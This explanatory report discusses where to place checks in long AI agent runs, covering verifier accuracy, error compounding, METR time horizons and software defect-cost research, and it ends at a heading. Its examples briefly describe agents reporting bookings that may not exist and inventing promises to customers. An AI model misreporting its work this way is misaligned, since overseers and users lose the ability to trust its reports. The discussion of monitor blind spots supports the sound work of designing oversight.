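# Where to check the work in a long AI agent run: every step, milestones or the final output

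## What a check is and where in a run it can go

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program called the harness gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a database connection or a web browser. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the harness stops the run. A long task takes tens or hundreds of actions, and most of them build on earlier results, so a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. Whoever builds or supervises the agent has to decide whether to check the work after every action, after a few of them, at the end of each stage, or only when the final result is ready.

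A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final output. Papers also call it a trajectory or a rollout. A *step* is one action together with the observation that comes back. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a task followed by alternating actions and observations, and one of the coding agents in the study averaged about 46 steps per task. A *check* is any test of the work done so far, and a *verifier* is whatever carries it out. A *checkpoint* is a saved state that has passed a check. If later work goes wrong, the harness can do a *rollback*, which means returning to the checkpoint, discarding what came after it and having the agent redo that part.

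A verifier can examine the record of a run or the state of the world that the run leaves behind. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A check that reads only the agent's account has to trust much of what the agent reports. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that the record of a run may also leave out evidence of the final state that a verifier needs.

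### A sales report in 16 steps

Suppose a distributor uses an agent to compile a quarterly sales report and email it to clients. The work takes 16 steps, divided into four stages of four steps each.

- Steps 1 to 4 fetch the data: orders from three regional databases, then the quarter's exchange rates.
- Steps 5 to 8 clean and merge it: the agent removes duplicate orders, converts currencies, matches orders to clients and joins everything into one table.
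- Steps 9 to 12 compute totals, growth on the previous quarter, product rankings and charts.
- Steps 13 to 16 write the text, lay out the report, draft the email and send it.

*Sherlock* (2025) describes such a workflow as a graph of subtasks, each passing its output to the next. Here the graph is a straight line.

Suppose that at step 5 the agent misses the duplicates from one region because that region formats its order numbers differently. The run doesn't crash, but the region's sales are too high in every later figure, and at step 13 the agent writes a paragraph explaining growth that didn't happen. The table compares the placements, assuming that the verifier catches the mistake at its first opportunity and the harness then rolls back to the last checkpoint, or to the start if there is none.

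| Placement | Where the checks sit | Checks in a run without errors | Steps redone after the mistake at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output only | before step 16 sends the email | 1 | 15 |
| Every step | at each of the 16 steps | 16 | 1 |
| End of each stage | after steps 4, 8 and 12, and before step 16 | 4 | 4 |
| A few chosen steps | for example after step 8 and before step 16 | 2 | 8 |

The harness can pick which steps to check by a fixed rule, such as "after any merge and before any email". It can also let a model choose during the run. Zou and colleagues trained a small model that scores each action the agent proposes and triggers a closer check when the score is low.

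The table makes all four placements look better than they are, because a real verifier may miss a mistake in the work it checks. Someone reading the finished report would find a plausible total and a fluent explanation. Someone checking the order table after step 5 could count the repeated orders, but to recognize the mistake they would have to know that this step was supposed to remove them.

A check can also come before or after the action it concerns. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between verifying a complete plan before anything happens, verifying each action before the agent executes it, and analyzing the whole record afterwards. The first needs a complete plan, which many agents never write, and the last cannot prevent harm during the run. For most steps of the sales report, a check afterwards is good enough because the harness can restore a table. But it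 cannot recall an email, so the last check in every row comes before step 16.

### What happens after a check

The simplest check either accepts or rejects the work. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier this way in its mathematical model of agent costs. The verifier inspects the work and returns a tag, without adding any content. The harness then determines what happens after a rejection.

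A check can send the work back with comments if the verifier can identify what is wrong, for instance that the northern region's table still contains 212 repeated orders. The agent then fixes that fault and keeps the rest of its work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* includes a step like this, which returns failed checks and counterexamples to the agent while it is still working.

A rollback requires no diagnosis of the error. The harness restores the state saved after step 4, and the agent repeats steps 5 to 8. This works well when errors are random and a second attempt will probably avoid them, but badly when the agent has misunderstood something and will do so again. Zhao and colleagues assume in their basic model that errors are independent, but in their data the rate of wrong answers varied sharply between points in the task.

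The harness can also stop the run and ask a person, or decline to give an answer. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) includes this in its definition of verification. The definition also requires that a verdict come from a component separate from the one that produced the work, that the agent be bound by the verdict, and that the number of retries be finite. When the retries run out, the system reports which level of the work failed. In a pilot with a small model on questions that require several linked searches, the two configurations without verification answered none of ten questions, and every run ended at a step cap or a token limit. A configuration with verification answered eight of ten and declined the other two. The pilot had 47 runs across five configurations and did not separate the effect of the checks from that of other new controls on the loop, so it is better evidence about how runs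 end than about how accurate checked agents are.

### Choosing a candidate is a different operation

Many papers instead use "verification" to mean picking the best of several candidates that a system has produced. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes verifiers as models that score candidate outputs so that a system can search among them and select one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as determining whether a solution is correct, but its system compares runs in pairs, scores each on a 20-level scale and chooses a winner by tournament. Its reported accuracy, which rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale became finer, is the share of pairs in which the verifier scored a successful run above a failed one.

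If three runs each produce a sales report and all three reports contain the duplicates, a verifier that chooses the best one will still return a faulty report, while a verifier that accepts or rejects each report can reject all three. It is also hard to turn a good ranking into a good verdict, because somebody has to set a score below which work fails. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that when developers use verifier scores to decide whether to flag a run, they have no guarantee of how often the decision will be wrong. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* notes that the scores from Kwok and colleagues' method are often close together and do not show what the verifier checked.

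A system can choose between candidates at most of the points where it can accept or reject work. Zou and colleagues define choosing for finished runs, for candidate actions at every step, and for candidate actions at selected steps only. Choosing among three finished runs requires doing three runs, and the gains come partly from the extra attempts. When Kwok and colleagues pooled all the runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, 98.9% of the tasks had been solved in at least one run. That is the highest score a perfect chooser could reach by picking from all those runs, so it is little guide to how much a check would help an agent that makes one attempt.

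### Programs, models and people

A program can check any condition that can be stated exactly. In the sales report, it can test that no order number appears twice once all of them are in one format, and that the regional totals add up to the grand total. Anthropic's guide describes such code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but lists brittleness as its main weakness, because the code rejects valid work in a form its author did not expect. A model can judge whether the report's text follows from the figures, but it costs more and its verdicts vary from one call to the next. The judge may be the same model reviewing its own output, a separate model, or several models that argue before one decides. According to Anthropic, human review is slow and expensive, but developers use it as the standard for calibrating the models.

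All of them make two kinds of error. A *false accept* passes wrong work. In the example, it sends the duplicates to the next stage and, worse, makes the spoiled table a checkpoint, so a later rollback returns to a state that was already wrong. A *false reject* refuses correct work, so the agent redoes it and may get it wrong this time.

Measuring only one of the two can make a useless verifier look excellent. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested several verifiers on runs from a simulated customer-support desk, 100 of them correct and 300 with one planted fault each. The verifiers included two language models, with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

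| Verifier | Faulty runs accepted | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 33% | 0% |
| Larger model, told to check each step | 14% | 0% |
| Larger model, shown only the request and the final reply | 39% | 33% |
| Smaller model, told to check each step | 1% | 100% |

The smaller model caught nearly every fault because it rejected nearly everything. The program missed only faults of two types, for which it had no rule. When the larger model was told to check each step, almost all the faults it missed were promises to the customer that the agent had invented in its reply. These faults were planted in one small simulated world, and an agent's own mistakes will be a different mix.

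Model judges err in both directions, so nobody can assume in advance whether a given judge will be too strict or too lenient. In *PROBE* (2026), which tested whether agents had kept to written policies, a model judge reported violations in 159 of 207 cases, while people had found them in 42. The judge missed only 4 of those 42 but raised 121 false alarms. *ARE* (2025) reports the opposite on 450 hand-labelled runs, where a model given all of the agent's actions and the criteria accepted runs too readily.

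Programs do better than model judges when the thing to verify is the state of a file or an application. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of check with human verdicts on 120 desktop tasks. The program matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95. The judge worked from screenshots, in which two values typed into one spreadsheet cell look much like two values in neighbouring cells. But the programs needed debugging. In 450 trial runs, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to errors in the checking code.

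*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports user studies in which participants reading a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display made them faster and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't measure how often users approve something they should have rejected, but it does suggest that approval can become a habit.

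### Live checks and scores for training

Much of the research on judging steps is meant for training models. Developers build process reward models, which score intermediate steps, and use the scores to reward a model for good reasoning. These scores affect what the model does in future runs, while a live check affects what happens in the current one. Training can still improve a model on average when the scores are occasionally wrong, as long as the errors are not biased in one direction, but a single error in a live check may let this quarter's report go out with the duplicates in it.

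This report is about live checks, but research on training and on evaluating finished runs is relevant where it shows whether a step can be judged at all. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human labels and, in all three settings tested, found lower agreement on how an agent had worked than on what it had achieved. It attributes the gap to process being more subjective to judge. At Mohammadi's support desk, by contrast, the larger model caught every fault of the four types that left the reply unchanged. But the desk had a written procedure that said which steps must happen and in what order. Steps are probably easier to judge when there is a written description of a correct one.

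### Four quantities

Where to place checks depends on how often a step goes wrong, how much a check costs, how much it costs to redo work, and how reliable the verifier is. Zhao and colleagues modeled all four together and measured some of them on a chain of 16 arithmetic steps performed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check by the same model cost 87% as much as a step, so checking every step nearly doubles the cost even before the agent redoes any work.

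The agent's error rate alone can determine whether it is best to check nearly every step or only the final output. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates the best schedule for a person confirming a 16-step image-editing task, given the time it takes to confirm, find a mistake and redo the work. When each step is right 70% of the time or less, the person should confirm nearly every step. Above 80%, the best number of confirmations falls quickly, and at 99% it is best to confirm once, at the end.

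There is reason to check less often when each check takes a lot of resources, and more often when redoing work does. The effect of the verifier's reliability is less clear, because a check can introduce errors as well as catch them. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, independently each time, it would interrupt about 19% of flawless sales reports at least once when checking at the end of each stage, and 56% when checking at every step.

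## How errors build up over a run

In a long run, a small chance of error at each step produces a large chance of at least one error. Suppose each of the 16 steps in the sales report goes wrong 5% of the time, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues measured on their arithmetic chain. The chance that all 16 go right is 0.95^16, or 44%. In general, if each step goes wrong with probability e, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n.

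The formula relies on four premises:

- Steps fail independently, so an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- The error rate is the same at the last step as at the first.
- The agent never repairs an error.
- Every step matters, so a single error spoils the final output.

| Error rate per step | Success over 16 steps | Over 50 steps | Over 100 steps | Length at which success falls below 50% |
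|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 1% | 85% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a March 2023 talk that errors build up as language models write, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. If every token had a 1% chance of making the answer irreversibly wrong, fewer than 1% of 500-token answers would be right. Models now routinely write correct answers of that length, so either the error rate per token is tiny or some of the argument's premises are false.

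In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Solving it for length shows that an agent with an error rate of e can take ln(s) / ln(1 − e) steps with a success rate of s. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but doubles the length of run that an agent completes half the time, from 69 steps to 139.

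*Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, a May 2025 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, restated the argument in terms of time. Ord used results from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do. The results covered 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This model roughly fit METR's data, which Ord took as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

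### When the error rate rises during a run

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate stays constant, using a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got nearly every first turn right. But by turn 15 the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of the trials. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would not reach that failure rate until turn 69.

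Individual turns were becoming less accurate, possibly because the history was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no mistakes. Length alone hardly reduced the accuracy of models with over 200 billion parameters, but they too made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a series of mistakes with another mistake.

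Self-conditioning disappeared in models that reason before they answer. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. For models that didn't reason, removing old turns from the history helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Checking these models' work during the run therefore also helps prevent later errors, provided the harness deletes the bad answer. If the harness sends the work back with comments and leaves the failed attempt in the history, some of the self-conditioning probably remains.

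Most current agents do reason, so the effect of length may matter more for them. Anchan and Sen (2026) measured it in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* with an agent that processed one ledger transaction per step and kept a running balance. Some transactions could only be understood from earlier ones. For instance, a release returned the amount of a hold placed three to twelve steps earlier, but identified the hold only by its number. Each transaction added about 400 tokens to the agent's context, the text that the model reads at every step. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, set to reason briefly.

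In Anchan and Sen's test, the model got 2.1% of steps wrong while the context was below 2,000 tokens, 6.6% at 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, 23% at 20,000 to 25,000 and 68% above 36,000. These figures leave out percentage fees, which are usually wrong once the balance is wrong. Anchan and Sen graded the other steps only on whether the balance changed by the right amount, so the figures count new errors rather than errors carried forward in the balance. The results don't separate the effect of context length from that of earlier mistakes in the history.

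Using the error rate from the start of these runs badly overestimates the agent's chance of finishing without a mistake. Excluding fees, a ledger of 20 transactions has an average of 18 scored steps. At the early error rate of 2.1%, the formula gives a 68% chance of getting all 18 right, but the agent got every step right only 50% of the time. For ledgers of 50 transactions, the formula gives 38%, but the agent's actual rate was 6%.

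### Starting again with a fresh agent

If a long context causes errors, the harness can divide the work among several agents, each starting with a fresh context and a note from the previous agent. The note may leave out something that a later step needs. Anchan and Sen call the resulting loss the *handoff tax*, and they call the loss from a long context the *attention tax*.

To compare a single agent with a chain of fresh agents, Anchan and Sen convert each failure probability ε into a loss, −ln(1 − ε), so that they can add losses instead of multiplying chances of success. A single agent's total is the sum of its losses at each step as its context grows. A chain has lower losses at each step but adds a handoff tax every time the agent changes. The chain wins when the attention tax it avoids is greater than the sum of its handoff taxes. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, the chain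 never wins, because each handoff adds loss with no benefit.

They estimated both taxes from single-agent runs and from paired trials in which the same five transactions followed either the full history or a note. From these estimates, they calculated that a chain of agents doing five steps each should overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. They then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths. The table gives the share of ledgers with every scored step right and, for the chain, the balance copied correctly into every note.

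| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain did better than the single agent at every depth, and also when only the final balance counted. But all three depths lie beyond the predicted crossover, which had an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, so the experiment confirms that the chain does better on long ledgers but doesn't show where the crossover occurs. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete. The chain finished 11% of long ledgers correctly, which is better than one agent but too unreliable to use without checks.

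The handoffs had no checks, so the whole gain came from the fresh contexts. When a design divides a run into stages and checks each one, part of its benefit may therefore come from clearing the context. In an extreme case, Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each agent a single step, passing on the complete state and taking a vote on every answer.

How steeply errors rise also depends on what counts as an error. In a pilot, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong numbers stayed near 5%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0 to 25.5%. A program that looked for that line would have rejected a quarter of the responses, though a person reading them would have noticed little. Developers have to decide which of these failures matters before measuring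 an agent's error rate.

### Errors that don't last

The last two premises make the formula too pessimistic. If the agent asks for a table called "order" when its name is "orders", the database returns an error message and the agent corrects the name at the next step. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before later work depends on them, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n. With a 5% error rate and 80% of errors repaired, the 16-step report succeeds 85% of the time instead of 44%.

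To fix a mistake, an agent needs some sign that something is wrong. A misspelled table name triggers an error message, but the missed duplicates in the sales report give no such sign because the resulting table looks plausible. Sinha and colleagues' main measure counts a run as failed after any mistake, even one the model later corrects, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their results are therefore better evidence of how often models make mistakes than of how often an agent fails when it can undo them.

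Other errors are harmless, such as downloading a column that no later step uses. The most serious are *absorbing errors*, from which the run cannot return to a correct state unless the harness rolls it back. For example, if the agent deletes genuine orders along with the duplicates and overwrites its only copy of the data, later steps cannot recover the lost orders, however carefully the agent carries them out.

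Some failures in a long run don't come from any single task. In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) joined existing desktop tasks into chains of two to four and tested four agents. No agent completed more than 31% of the chains. When the agents received the tasks one at a time, they often failed at managing the session, such as by making fragmented progress or by no longer engaging at later turns. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks would miss these failures. The study has no separate success rates for exactly the same tasks, so it can't show how large the resulting error would be.

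### Testing the half-life on METR's time horizons

METR runs each agent several times on each of its tasks and fits a curve that relates success to how long the task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon in the same way. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon.

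The first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026 but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so newer models may not provide a better test.

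Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with task length. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 for a constant hazard and less than 1 for a falling one. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. This is closer to the figures for Opus 4.5 than the constant-hazard prediction, but still too high. Ord was puzzled that the model's κ was similar to that of other agents, and suspected noise.

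In METR's curves, a "falling hazard" means that success declines more slowly from short tasks to long ones than a constant hazard would predict. Differences in difficulty can produce that pattern on their own. The curves don't show that agents make fewer errors as a run goes on, which would be the opposite of what happened on the ledger, because they are based on whether each attempt at a task passed or failed, not on when in the run something went wrong.

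Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each group. Across the whole set, the agent has a 50% horizon of about 3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Failures on hard tasks pull the 80% horizon down, while easy tasks keep success above 50% for longer.

METR's tasks do vary this much. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay. He also noted that the human curve, which declines even more slowly, mixes people of different ability. So the lower κ for people may mean that they correct mistakes better, as Hamilton suggests, or it may partly result from this mix of abilities.

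METR's curve fitting also lowers the ratio. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, which flattens the curve, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR counted every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, a ratio above 0.2. The task lengths are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and had estimated the rest. Correcting for this noise, under several choices of curve, gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.23 for Opus 4.6, although METR stresses how uncertain they are.

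A single constant hazard therefore describes the full set of tasks poorly, but the hazard could still be constant within each task. Much of the gap between 0.10 and 0.32 probably comes from the measurement, and a mix of hard and easy tasks could explain the rest.

It is even harder to tell from the data how long a task an agent can complete with high reliability, which a developer needs to know before leaving it unchecked. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. These horizons also can't be converted into error rates per step, because they measure how long a person would take, and agents often need fewer actions for the same task.

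### Estimating the error rate from logs

A developer has to measure the error rate on their own runs. The quickest estimate uses only final results. If a share S of runs with n steps succeeds, the implied error rate per step is 1 − S^(1/n). When 60% of the 16-step sales reports are right, the rate is 3.1%. This is an average rate of errors that survive and spoil the output. A developer can't tell from it where those errors occur or how many others the agent repaired.

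To count how often agents make new errors, someone has to label individual steps in a sample of runs, including successful ones, and judge each step on what it did with the input it received. Otherwise the count can be badly wrong, as the ledger experiment shows. In the chain of fresh agents, the share of wrong fees rose from 7% in the first ten transactions to 72% after the fiftieth. But the agents calculated fees just as well late in the ledger: when the balance before the fee was right, Anchan and Sen found errors in 5 of 91 early fees and 3 of 55 late ones. Nearly all the late failures came from a balance that was already wrong.

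The next task is to follow each error to the end of the run. Suppose the logs of 100 sales reports contain 1,600 steps and 80 errors:

| What became of the error | Number | Example | What a check right after it would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repaired it | 40 | a misspelled table name | at most the steps spent on the repair |
| It was harmless | 16 | an extra column that nothing uses | nothing, and redoing the step costs money |
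| It stayed, but was easy to correct | 16 | a wrong label on a chart | little, if a check before the email also finds it |
| It was absorbing | 8 | genuine orders deleted from the only copy | all the work that followed it |

Counting all 80 errors gives an error rate of 5% and a predicted success rate of 44%. Counting only the 24 errors that stayed and mattered gives 1.5% and 79%. A developer who used the 5% rate would check far too often, and many of the checks would interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem itself. The 8 absorbing errors, one in every 200 steps, are the main reason to check during the run and not only at the end. Because these errors are so rare, planting faults can show more quickly which kinds the agent repairs.

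The developer should also compare the error rate at early and late steps, in short and long contexts, and before and after a first mistake. If hard tasks often end early, most late steps come from easy tasks, and a rising error rate can look flat. Comparing early and late steps within the same runs avoids this.

Labels from a model judge need to be corrected using human labels. A judge that catches every real error but also flags 5% of correct steps would inflate a true error rate of 5% to nearly 10%. The predicted success rate of the sales report would then fall from 44% to 19%.

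Even if every label were correct and steps were independent, 80 errors in 1,600 steps would be compatible with any true error rate from about 3.9% to 6.1%, and so with a predicted success rate anywhere from 53% down to 37%. Errors tend to cluster in difficult runs, so the real range is wider, and the developer should calculate it by resampling whole runs, as Anchan and Sen did with whole ledgers. Even after 300 steps without an error, the true rate could still be 1%, enough to spoil about one sales report in seven.

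## Whether errors cost more the later they are found

A developer who has estimated how often an agent makes errors also needs to know how much more an error costs the later it is found. If the cost rises steeply, frequent checks are worthwhile even when errors are rare, but if it barely rises, a single check before the email goes out may be enough. Software engineers have argued over the same question for 50 years. Many believe that a defect, a mistake in a program or its plans, costs up to 100 times more to fix when found late.

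### Boehm's curve

The claim goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defense contractor TRW, who published his first figures in 1976 and a fuller chart in a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart plots the relative cost of fixing an error against the stage at which the team fixes it, from writing the requirements to operating the system. The data came from large systems at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about 100-fold on large projects even before delivery, and much less on small projects.

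Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, explained that mistakes cost more to fix later because more work depends on them. A team that finds a wrong requirement during testing has to rework the finished design, code, documentation and training material, then test everything again. He added that on large projects requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors, so most errors are made early and have a long time to affect later work.

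Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" partly because the ratio was closer to 5:1 for small, noncritical systems. Good architecture could also hold down the cost on large critical systems, such as their example of a million-line system, by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

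### The evidence behind the curve

Laurent Bossavit, a software developer, traced this and other well-known claims about software to their sources. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), he disputes the curve by arguing that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which had found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

Other versions of the claim have even weaker evidence. Many web articles reproduce a chart from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to the newsletter Computer Things, Bossavit searched for the study and concluded that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training program. In *Diseased disciplines*, he describes another chart, whose author had admitted that the study behind it didn't record repair times accurately and used averages from other studies instead. *An apology to readers of Test-Driven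 iOS Development*, by a textbook author who had repeated the claim, points out that figures between 5:1 and 100:1 compare the cost of *changes* before and after delivery, and many changes are not repairs.

Morgan (2018) objected in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that poor evidence for a claim doesn't make it false. Testing the claim required measuring repair times on many projects.

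In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) did so with records from 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Most were small, and the median team had six people and worked for 61 days. The projects produced banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices, among other things. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time and record every defect that gets past the stage where it arose. For each review, inspection or test, Menzies and colleagues took the time spent finding defects, fixing them and confirming the fixes, and divided it by the number of defects removed.

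| Where the defect arose | Fixed in a review at the same stage | Fixed in unit testing | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 12 | 14 | 13 |

The figures in the table are medians. The largest rise is 2.5-fold, and Menzies and colleagues could not distinguish it from chance. They found only one significant increase in the whole dataset, a tripling for planning errors fixed in unit testing. The rise was only a little larger for the slowest repairs. At the 90th percentile, a requirements error took 42 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 126 minutes in system testing.

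Greg Wilson (2021), who had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years, wrote in a review of the same title that the study's data had changed his mind. The data rule out a 100-fold rise before delivery on projects like these, but not a modest one, because repair times varied so widely that the statistical test could easily miss a doubling. The averaging method could also hide errors that took much longer to fix. If a tester spent two hours on one requirements error and almost no time on eleven trivial coding errors in the same task, all twelve would count as ten minutes each.

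Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) supports a modest rise in repair time the later a defect is found. It plots 7,000 defects from a single safety-critical project, where repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery. On that curve, a defect found four phases after the mistake takes twice as long to fix as one found one phase after.

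### Defects found late may differ in kind

The curve is steepest after delivery, where Menzies and colleagues had no data. They respond that the older studies also reported 40-fold to 100-fold increases before delivery, and that their own projects showed no such increases. But the teams in those projects used the Team Software Process, which is designed to remove errors early, and they removed 44% of their defects before coding. The process may therefore have prevented the errors that would have been hardest to fix. Menzies and colleagues accept that late errors may still be harder to fix in very large systems or badly run projects.

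Both sides face a more basic difficulty, which is that defects found late may differ in kind from those found early. Boehm and Basili note that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defects. For example, people reading code easily miss a fault that appears only when two processes run at the same time, while a test may expose it. Such a fault is hard to fix whenever it is found. If late tests mostly catch hard faults, the average repair cost will rise from stage to stage even if delay adds nothing. If they also catch many trivial faults, the average may stay flat even though delay makes each fault more expensive to fix. Separating the effect of delay from the mix of faults would require comparing the cost of fixing the same defect early and late, but project records contain each defect only once.

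A developer who compares early and late repairs in an agent's logs has this problem too. Agents quickly repair many of the errors that trigger an error message, so the errors that reach the final check are mostly ones that produce no message. Those errors would probably take longer to diagnose at any point in the run.

Finding an error early can also take more work than finding it later. Shape of Code points out that some mistakes only come to light at a later stage. In the sales report, the duplicates are hard to recognize right after step 5. At step 10, when the agent computes growth over the previous quarter, the affected region may show an obviously implausible jump. This makes the error easier to find, although the repair is larger after five more steps.

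### Four costs of discovering an agent's error late

Boehm's explanation is still useful for agents because it ties the cost of an error to the work that depends on it. However, we can't derive a multiplier for agents from the software data. The extra work of correcting an agent's error late consists of finding the faulty step, redoing the steps that depend on it, re-reading a longer history, and dealing with harm outside the run.

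Finding the faulty step should usually take an agent's supervisor less effort than it takes a human team. The harness can record every action and result, whereas a team has to reconstruct decisions from documents and memory, sometimes after the person responsible has left. If the harness also saves the state after each step, a verifier can use binary search. To find an error somewhere in the first 15 steps, it checks the state after step 8, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on, for at most four checks. This works only if the verifier can recognize a wrong state and the error stays visible in later states. A later section covers how accurately models can locate the faulty step.

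Redoing a step takes an agent minutes and a little money, far less than a team needs to revise a design, rewrite documents and retrain users. But an agent may have to redo a larger share of the work, because a rollback also discards steps the mistake didn't affect, which people would normally leave alone. The harness can avoid some of this waste if the agent wrote scripts to do the work. After removing the duplicates from the order table, the harness can rerun the saved scripts for steps 6 to 12 without calling the model, and the agent need only rewrite the text and the email.

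Redoing steps can also introduce new errors. At an error rate of 5% per step, the agent repeats four steps without a mistake 81% of the time, but twelve steps only 54% of the time. A late rollback is therefore more likely to lead to another.

Harm outside the run is about as serious whether a person or an agent caused it. A client who receives inflated sales figures needs a correction, and may trust the next report less. But an agent can take many more actions before anybody notices, because it works quickly and doesn't stop to mention its doubts to a colleague. This harm also depends less on how many steps have passed than on what those steps did. In the sales report example, there is none until step 16 sends the email.

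The longer history is the one cost that is clearly larger for agents than for engineers. An agent's harness typically sends the model the conversation so far on every call, including old tool results, whereas an engineer doesn't reread the whole project before typing each line. The model's provider charges for everything the harness sends.

### The token arithmetic

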